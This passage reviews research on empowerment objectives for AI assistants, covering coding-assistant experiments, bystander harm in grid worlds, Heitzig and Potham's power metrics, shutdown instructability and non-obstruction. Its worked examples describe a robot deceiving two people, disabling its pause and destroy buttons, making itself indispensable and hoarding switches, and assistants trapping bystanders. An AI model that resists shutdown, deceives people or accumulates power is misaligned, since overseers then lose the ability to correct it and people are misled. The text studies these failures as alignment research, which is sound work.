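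1. Over a long enough horizon, a single action has no lasting effect on where the person ends up. It is still informative about the distant future, because the person's goal affects both this action and all the later ones. So the action can't reveal more about the distant future than it reveals about the goal.
2. The person picks each action with probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the action's value for their goal. A choice can therefore reveal the goal only to the extent that the person favours better actions.
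3. So if actions reveal a lot about the goal, the person must be earning more than they would by acting at random.

The first step changes what the theorem is about, because in this limit effective empowerment measures how much people's actions reveal about their goals instead of how much those actions cause. The visitor's presses similarly revealed which lamp was lit.

The last step has a short proof for a single choice. Let v be the average value of what the person picks and u the average value of all the options. With natural logarithms, the divergence of the person's choice from a random one is βv minus the logarithm of the average of e^(βQ). That logarithm is at least βu, by Jensen's inequality, so the information the choice gives about the goal is at most β(v − u). The gain over choosing at random, v − u, is therefore at least that information divided by β.

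The published proof uses the square of the reward at this point, which does not work in general, so the formula needs correcting, though the idea behind the theorem still holds. Suppose a person has 1,000 options and wants only one, which is worth 1, and β = 1. Their choice carries 0.001 units of information about what they want. The squared bound allows only about 0.000001, whereas the bound just derived allows 0.0017.

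Myers and colleagues repeated the block-moving task with 2, 5, 7 and 10 blocks. With two blocks, AvE did about as well as their method and learned faster. With more blocks, AvE did worse than an assistant that moved at random, while their method did much better. They then used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen, with a computer model that imitates human players in the role of the person.

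| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the person's reward | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The random assistant did about as well as the rival methods or better, so the empowerment assistant's lead over those methods doesn't mean much. Its 21% to 40% improvement over the random assistant is more informative. In one kitchen, the empowerment assistant waited for the person to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, even though a second pot was nearly full. It followed the person's lead, as the objective requires, but this may not have been the quickest way to make soup.

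The assistant has to observe the person's actions and learn by trial and error alongside them. Both are easier with a simulated person than with a real one.

### Writing the code that anyone could predict

Many programming assistants in use today suggest too much code at once. A programmer accepts a long block and then has to fix the part where the assistant guessed wrong. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to end its suggestion where the programmer has a real decision to make.

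They reason that someone typing routine code has little empowerment. If everyone can predict the next line, an observer who sees it typed learns almost nothing about how the program will turn out. An assistant that writes the predictable part brings the programmer sooner to a point where their choice makes a difference.

The training method, called Empower, needs only finished programs:

1. Take a program and cut it at a random point.
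2. Ask a language model how likely each next token is, given the text so far. A token is a word or a piece of one.
3. Multiply these probabilities together, token by token, and keep the longest continuation whose total probability is above 2^(−η).
4. Train the assistant to suggest exactly that continuation.

Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 99%, 95%, 90% and 50%. Their running products are 99%, 94%, 85% and 42%. With η = 0.32, the cut-off is about 80%, so the assistant learns to suggest the first three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer. With η = 4, the cut-off is about 6%, and the suggestion would include the fourth token and probably more.

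The link to empowerment depends on several approximations:

- Ellis and colleagues use effective empowerment but consider only the influence of the next token, with no credit for influence later on.
- They replace the mutual information between that token and the future text with the token's entropy, which can't be smaller.
- They use a language model's probabilities in place of the programmer's own. The model sees the code so far but not the problem that the programmer is trying to solve.
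- They estimate the entropy from the one token that the programmer actually wrote. If a token had a 99% chance and the programmer wrote something with a 1% chance, the estimate is 6.6 bits, although the true entropy is only 0.08.

The second approximation works for predictable text, which does have low effective empowerment, so the method is right to leave it to the assistant. But unpredictable text may have high effective empowerment without mattering much. If the finished program still contains the token, the token can be recovered from it exactly, so the two quantities are equal. A programmer who can't decide whether to call a variable "total" or "result" then has 1 bit of effective empowerment, the same as one who is deciding between two algorithms.

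The first tests used larger language models as simulated programmers. These models also wrote the training data, which consisted of attempted solutions to 4,138 competition problems. On 554 new problems, the simulated programmer and the assistant took turns, and the programmer could accept or reject each suggestion before adding up to ten tokens. Ellis and colleagues compared Empower with untrained assistants and with assistants trained to suggest a fixed or random number of tokens. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

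| Simulated programmer | Assistant | With Empower | With the best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 27B | Llama 3.1, 8B | 17.6 | 7.0 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | Qwen3, 8B | 17.8 | 10.1 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | Qwen3, 14B | 17.0 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | Llama 3.1, 8B | 28.2 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | Qwen3, 8B | 21.8 | 19.8 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | Qwen3, 14B | 24.9 | 17.4 |

Empower came first every time, although its 2-point lead in the fifth row is within the margin of error. The abstract gives an average improvement of 192% over an assistant trained on fixed-length text, but only one of the six pairings comes close to that figure. Compared with the assistant trained on 20 tokens at a time, the average improvement across all six is about 107%. The results don't include a simulated programmer working alone, so we can't tell whether any of these assistants was better than having no assistant.

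Accepting more suggestions didn't always mean solving more problems. With the 70B programmer, untrained assistants limited to ten tokens had 54% to 60% of their suggestions accepted, against 32% to 49% for Empower, but they led to fewer correct programs. Ellis and colleagues therefore also calculated a score that is 0 for a wrong program and otherwise

0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written)

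A correct program scores 0.86 if the programmer had to read 500 tokens and write 200. Empower also had the highest average on this measure in all six pairings.

Eighteen people then each worked on one of two Python problems, first alone for up to 25 minutes and then for up to 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. One assistant was Empower with η = 4, the setting that pilot participants had liked best. The other was the same model without training, limited to 20 tokens.

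| | Empower | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

Fourteen of the 18 participants said they would enjoy using Empower more. If people had no preference, 14 or more would choose it only about 1.5% of the time. Seventeen said they had to delete its work less often. Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance. The published results don't show whether people solved more problems with it.

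This is the best evidence so far that real people like an assistant designed with empowerment in mind. It is weaker evidence for empowerment as an objective, because the method never estimates how a suggestion changes what the programmer can do later. It trains the assistant to continue only while the text is predictable, which a designer might well try for other reasons. Comparing it with another rule for stopping when the assistant is unsure would help to show whether people like the assistant because of empowerment or simply because it stops when unsure.

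### When someone else is in the room

All of these assistants help one person. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied what happens to a bystander. In their example, a scheduling assistant keeps booking scarce meeting rooms for a manager, so the rest of the team can no longer arrange their own work.

The test environments are 5 by 5 grids with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each walk towards a goal, and each gets a new goal after reaching one. The assistant learns to maximise either the user's effective empowerment or the user's progress towards an inferred goal. Neither reward includes the bystander.

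The researchers estimate a person's empowerment by simulating three steps. They try each of the person's possible actions in the first step, have everyone move at random for the remaining two, and measure how much the first action reveals about the person's final position. They sum these estimates over an episode, with discounting. The assistant disempowers the bystander if the bystander's total is lower than with an assistant that acts at random.

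Yang and colleagues tested 100 randomly generated layouts for each of four sets of abilities. The table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

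The first two rows show no significant difference between the objectives. The last two show a large one, with the assistant that maximised empowerment doing less harm. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander as a nuisance and froze them whenever they moved near the user. The empowerment-maximising assistant assumed that the bystander moves at random when it calculated the user's empowerment, so it had already allowed for the interference and had less reason to stop it.

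The assistants harmed bystanders in several ways. One assistant, which could only push boxes, pushed them towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another built a narrow passage out of boxes and stayed in it. In a third layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and the assistant never removed it because removing it would not have benefited the user.

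The last case shows how much the results depend on the comparison. An assistant that did nothing would also have left the bystander in the corner. Leaving the bystander there counts as disempowerment only because an assistant that moves boxes at random would sometimes free the bystander by accident. The definition also counts any loss, however small. If an assistant had no systematic effect, chance alone could produce a loss in about half the layouts. The 96% rate is therefore much more convincing than the rates between 43% and 61%, which are hard to interpret without knowing the size of the losses.

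Yang and colleagues also prove that a bystander loses overall if the assistant chooses actions that help the user and hurt the bystander often enough for the losses to outweigh any gains from its other behaviour. This is almost true by definition, but it makes clear that the layout must offer opportunities for harm and the assistant must take them.

As a remedy, they tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested this in 110 layouts where people had to fetch a key before entering their goal. In 106 of these, an assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander. The joint objective significantly increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. Across all 106, the bystander also reached more goals, but the user reached fewer.

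A designer could give the user more weight, but the experiment doesn't show how much. A weighted sum also lets the assistant take power from one person whenever another gains enough. With many bystanders, the assistant would need to know what actions each can take.

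## Measures of human power built from goals

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes an alternative to a weighted sum of people's empowerment. It keeps the aim of empowering people but adds up power across people differently, and it measures each person's power by the number of goals they can reliably attain instead of by channel capacity. The robot considers many goals that people might have and estimates how well they would do at each, without trying to work out what anyone currently wants.

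Potham and Max Harms (2025) propose a narrower aim, in which an AI's only objective is to empower one designated person to guide and correct it. Heitzig and Potham hope instead that an AI will accept correction as a by-product of empowering people in general.

### From goals to bits

The calculation has seven steps:

1. **Goals.** A goal is a set of states that someone might want to bring about, such as all the states in which a parcel has arrived. Attaining it counts as 1 and failing counts as 0, so the value of a goal is a probability, discounted for delay. Nobody can dominate the total by having stronger wishes.
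2. **Expectations.** For each goal and action, the robot calculates the person's own estimate Q of their chance of success. This uses the person's beliefs about what other people will do, including social norms. It also assumes that the robot will do the worst thing it hasn't ruled out by a binding commitment.
3. **Behaviour.** The person sometimes acts from habit and otherwise picks each action with probability proportional to e^(βQ). With β = 0 they choose at random, and with a large β they almost always pick the best action.
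4. **Attainment.** V(g) is the probability that a person who behaves like this attains goal g, given what the robot will actually do.
5. **Adding up goals.** The effective number of goals is X = Σ V(g)^ζ, and the person's power is W = log₂ X bits. Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2.
6. **Adding up people.** The robot's reward is −(Σ X^(−ξ))^η, where the sum runs over people. With ξ = 1, each person contributes 1/X.
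7. **Adding up time.** The robot adds up these rewards over the future, with discounting. It then picks each action with probability proportional to (−T)^(−β′), where T is the expected total after that action, always a negative number, and β′ sets how strongly the robot favours better actions.

The pessimism in step 2 gives the robot a reason to make commitments, because ruling out bad behaviour raises the person's estimates and helps them choose well. It isn't meant to be realistic. Step 7 uses "soft" maximisation because any formula for power will miss something important, and an agent that fully maximised the formula might sacrifice whatever is missing.

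For a perfectly rational person, with every outcome counted as a goal and ζ = 1, X is the sum of best probabilities, which lies between empowerment and the reachable-state count. Setting ζ = 2 rewards reliability. The faulty typewriter with 26 keys drops to 2.70 bits, while a machine with 13 perfect keys stays at 3.70. Of the two devices, the three-button one scores higher once it works more than 82% of the time, a threshold between those for average attainable utility (78%) and empowerment (90%).

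### Two people and two drinks

Suppose Ana and Ben are both perfectly rational, and each might want tea or coffee. The robot can share its parts equally, giving each of them a machine that makes the chosen drink 85% of the time and the other drink the rest of the time. Or it can favour Ana, giving her a machine that always makes the drink she chooses and Ben a machine that only makes tea.

| | Share | Favour Ana |
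|---|---|---|
| Ana's chance of getting tea, coffee | 85%, 85% | 100%, 100% |
| Ben's chance of getting tea, coffee | 85%, 85% | 100%, 0% |
| Empowerment, Ana + Ben (bits) | 0.39 + 0.39 = 0.78 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| W, Ana + Ben (bits) | 0.53 + 0.53 = 1.06 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Robot's reward (ξ = η = 1) | −1.38 | −1.50 |

With sharing, each person's X is 2 × 0.85² = 1.445, so the reward is −2/1.445 ≈ −1.38. If the robot favours Ana, X is 2 for her and 1 for Ben, and the reward is −(1/2 + 1) = −1.5.

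A robot that maximised total empowerment would favour Ana, while Heitzig and Potham's robot leans towards sharing. Much of this difference comes from how the two measures treat unreliable machines rather than from a concern for equality. The robot maximising total empowerment would favour sharing if the shared machines worked more than 89% of the time. Summing W instead lowers that threshold to 84%, and the rule for combining people's scores lowers it only slightly further, to 82%.

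The robot doesn't always choose the action with the highest reward. This randomness protects against errors in the formula, but it has a large drawback. With the settings from Heitzig and Potham's experiment (η = 1.1 and β′ = 5), and ignoring later steps, the robot would share with a probability of 61% and favour Ana with a probability of 39%.

### What the robot would do

In the experiment, a locked door on a small grid kept a simulated person from reaching some cells. Every open cell was a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. Opening the door also raises the person's empowerment and the number of cells within reach, so the result doesn't show that the new measure works better than the old ones.

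The more distinctive predictions come from small examples that Heitzig and Potham solved on paper. In one, the robot can do either of two tasks and has two unlabelled buttons. A person who doesn't know what the buttons do presses one at random. Labelling the buttons commits the robot to a response for each and lets the person choose a task, so the robot will label them if it expects the person to be reasonably rational. Channel capacity doesn't reward labelling, because it depends on what the buttons do and not on whether the person knows.

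The robot also limits the number of options it offers. If each of k options fulfils a different goal, a person picks the right one with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1), so longer menus lead to more mistakes. X is largest at

k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

With β = 3 and ζ = 2, the best menu has about 19 options. Heitzig and Potham present this as a way to avoid overwhelming people, whereas a robot that maximised empowerment would add options without limit. But a person with 19 options would pick the right one only 53% of the time, compared with 95% if they had two. With ζ = 2, any fairly rational person would get what they want from their best menu about half the time, and most people would probably call that overwhelming.

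Some of the predictions are worrying. Suppose two people each decide whether to yield or press on. If both yield, each succeeds with probability 3/4. If only one yields, that person succeeds with probability 1/3 and the other is certain to succeed. If neither yields, each succeeds with probability 1/6. When both have correct beliefs, one of them yields, and the robot's reward is −(1 + 9) = −10. If the robot can convince each of them that the other will press on, both yield and its reward is −3.6, so it deceives them both. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for false beliefs about how others will behave.

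### Deriving the formula from requirements

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a similar objective from stated requirements. They no longer build in a pessimistic person and accept any model of how people behave given their goals. Their main requirements for one person's power are:

- All goals count alike, and goals that the person attains equally well in two situations don't affect which situation ranks higher.
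- Adding an unattainable goal changes nothing.
- Moving some probability of success from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power.
- Discounting all goals by the same factor doesn't change any ranking.
- Power over two unconnected parts of life adds up.

These leave only one family of formulas:

1. By the first two requirements, power must depend on a sum Σ f(V) over goals, where f(0) = 0.
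2. By the third, f must curve upwards, so that going from 80% to 90% adds more than going from 10% to 20%.
3. By the fourth, multiplying every V by the same factor can't change a ranking. Only powers of V and the logarithm have this property. The logarithm and negative powers are undefined at 0, and f curves upwards, so f must be a constant multiple of V^ζ with ζ > 1.
4. For two unconnected parts of life, a goal is now a pair of goals, and their probabilities multiply. The sum over all pairs is therefore the product of the two separate sums. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so power is I = log₂ Σ V^ζ, measured in bits.

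Similar requirements for groups of people give

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), summed over people

One of them is that adding a person with unlimited power changes nothing, and another is that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one is an improvement. With the same estimates of V, this ranks Ana and Ben's situations in the same order as the 2025 reward did. Heitzig and Potham combine P over time and over possible futures in much the same way, giving extra weight to the times and futures in which people have the least power.

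The requirements fix the shape of the formula, but a designer still has to choose ζ, ξ and several other parameters. The third requirement can also cause a problem. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether it rains on someone's picnic. If we count only these two outcomes, X is 2 × (1/2)² = 1/2. If the robot could control the weather and chose rain, X would be 1. The person's measured power would rise by one bit, even though they would have no more say over the weather than before.

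Giving every goal the same weight also brings back the problem of options that nobody wants. In the earlier example, an assistant could either help a person reach one of four goals or unlock a board of seven unrelated switches. The person has three steps and can flip at most one switch at each, so they can reach 64 of the board's 128 arrangements. If every final outcome counts as a goal and the person is perfectly rational, X is 64 with the board and 5 with the help (one of the four goals, or none), so the assistant unlocks the board. Its choice depends on which goals are on the list. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a poor list could distort the measure and suggest making every state a goal instead. For a perfectly rational person in a world without randomness, the measure then becomes a discounted count of reachable states.

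### Confirmation, pausing and destruction

The 2026 paper revisits several of the earlier examples. In one, a person wants the robot to do one of two things and gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. The robot can ask for confirmation, and it starts again if the answers don't match. Asking for confirmation once reduces the chance that the robot does the wrong thing from 10% to about 1.2%. With a discount rate of 0.99, one confirmation request is best. The 2025 paper found that two were best, because its formula left out the delay from the final, successful round of questions.

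In another example, a robot can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. Heitzig and Potham find that it will usually disable the second, because destruction would end its help permanently. It will also disable the pause button if it expects the person to press it often, so the people most inclined to pause the robot lose the ability to do so. Suppose the person can attain 100 goals with the robot's help and 90 without it. Having a pause button adds one more thing the person can do, but they can attain ten fewer goals in each step the robot is paused. With a discount rate of 0.99, the robot disables the button if it expects the person to press it more than about 9% of the time.

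Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, study what it takes for a person to stay in control of an off-switch. They call an AI shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- It shuts down whenever the person asks.
- It ensures that the person asks whenever they would be better off with it shut down.
- Shutting it down never leaves the person, on average, below some neutral level of utility.

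An AI that meets all three conditions is beneficial on average. The person asks it to stop whenever continuing would be worse, and it does, so the person does at least as well as if the AI always shut down. By the third condition, shutting down is acceptable. Without that condition, an AI could obey every request and still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Heitzig and Potham's objective doesn't include the third condition, and the more people would lose without the robot, the stronger its reason to disable the buttons. To address this, they make the robot assume that it might stop working at any time, which should discourage it from making people depend on it.

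### Non-obstruction

Alex Turner's idea of non-obstruction, which Carey and Everitt treat as a formal account of human control, avoids adding up goals at all. An AI is non-obstructive for a set of goals if, for every goal g in the set,

V(g, AI on) ≥ V(g, AI off)

where V(g, AI on) is how well people would do at g with the AI switched on if they pursued g as well as they are able. Their real abilities count, not those of a perfect planner.

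Suppose that without the robot, Ana and Ben would each have a machine that works 60% of the time. Sharing raises their chances of achieving every goal. Favouring Ana cuts Ben's chance of getting coffee from 60% to 0, so it is obstructive no matter how much Ana gains.

Turner offered the idea as an explanation of why people want to be able to correct an AI, not as a rule for training one. We don't know exactly which goals are right, so we want an AI that leaves us able to pursue many of them. Letting people correct the AI is one way to do that. But an AI that gives people a lot of money and then switches itself off obstructs hardly anyone, even though nobody can correct it. And an AI that accepts every correction can still obstruct people if it acts too fast for them to correct it.

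Non-obstruction would have odd effects as a strict rule. Suppose people can't yet tell which of two goals is theirs, and the plan they would follow without the AI achieves 100% of what is possible for one goal but only 40% for the other. The AI could show them a plan that achieves 99% for both, but the rule forbids this because the first goal loses 1%. Turner has accepted that the rule needs a small margin, such as allowing losses of up to 2%.

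The comparison with the AI switched off also becomes too lenient if another AI would destroy the world in that case, because almost anything then counts as non-obstructive. Turner suggests imagining what people could achieve by their own efforts over a limited time, perhaps a month. But if the comparison overestimates people's abilities, the AI could satisfy the rule while leaving them in a position where only a near-perfect plan avoids disaster.

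Heitzig and Potham mention that their measure could serve as a similar limit. The AI would help its current user but take only actions that don't reduce the combined power of all people in the long run. That limit is looser, since it allows one person to lose the ability to reach a goal if others gain enough.

### Gains and losses between people

Their rule gives the weakest people some protection. With ξ = 1, reducing one person from two options to one adds 1/2 to the sum of 1/X. Giving more options to another person who already has two always subtracts less than 1/2, however many are added, so that person's gain can't justify the loss. Heitzig and Potham connect this to the idea that everyone has some minimal rights.

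The protection fails as soon as two people benefit. If two others go from two options each to five, the sum falls by 0.6, which outweighs the 0.5. In general, one person's last choice is safe against gains by k others who start with two options each only if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. Protecting it against gains by a million others would require ξ to be about 20, and the robot's objective would then depend almost entirely on the power of the least powerful person.

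The rule doesn't always lead the robot to divide resources equally either. If a person's power in bits is the square of their share of some resource, an equal split gives each of two people 0.25 bits, and the robot would give one of them everything instead. Heitzig and Potham show that the robot splits the resource evenly if power rises in proportion to it or more slowly.

Adding a person to the population always lowers P, because everyone with limited power adds something to the sum. With ξ = 1, P is 10 for a population of one person with 10 bits of power and 9 for a population of two such people. This does no harm while the set of people is fixed. But a robot that could influence how many people are born would have a reason to keep the number down, and it would be dangerous to stop counting people once they die, because their deaths would then raise P. Heitzig and Potham expect their approach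 to face questions of population ethics, as other approaches do.

Some goals harm other people, and the formula gives these the same weight as any others. Suppose Ana and Ben each have two attainable goals, and the robot can give Ana a weapon that adds a third. If she uses it, the weapon is spent, Ana is back to two goals, and Ben permanently has only one. With ξ = η = 1 and a discount rate of 0.99, the robot gives her the weapon if it expects the probability that she uses it to be below about 1 in 300 per step. If both start with 100 goals, the threshold is about 1 in a million. An extra goal counts for more when people have few, so the robot is most willing to arm people with few other options.

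In this example, the robot is no more reluctant to provide the means to harm others than the means of self-harm, although Heitzig and Potham expect that its aversion to inequality would make it more reluctant. The formula doesn't depend on who holds which amount of power, so if Ana and Ben start out with equal power, the robot's threshold is the same whether the weapon would hurt Ben or Ana. Weighting goals by how acceptable they are would help, but someone would have to set the weights.

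### The robot's beliefs and the robot's power

The robot's choice also depends on how rational it assumes people are. With β = 5, Ana would press the right button on a perfect machine 99% of the time, and the robot still prefers to share the parts. With β = 3, she would press it 95% of the time, and the robot prefers to favour her. People in this model make more mistakes with the shared machines, because the right button is less clearly better on an unreliable machine. So a small change in how often the robot expects people to press the right button can decide whether Ben gets a choice. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce a model of people that is convenient but wrong. But a robot whose model allows β to change has a reason to help people make better decisions.

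Neither version of the objective counts the robot's own power. Heitzig and Potham describe a robot that opens a series of boxes, each containing switches that control different aspects of the world. Fewer than half of the switches in each box have labels that people can read. The robot gives those to the person it is helping and keeps the rest, because handing over switches that nobody can use would delay the next box. It therefore ends up with more power than the person, although it has no use for the switches. The robot also flips all the switches it kept if the next box won't open until it does.

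Heitzig and Potham think it is debatable whether this is a problem, since the person gains power as well. It seems a serious one if the robot's model of people is wrong, because the person may then be too weak to correct it. Soft maximisation adds a further risk because it gives every available action some probability, so a robot holding a switch that would destroy the world will sometimes flip it. The robot can take this into account and stop opening boxes when such switches become too common. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the robot should overestimate its future mistakes when it plans and make fewer of them when it acts.
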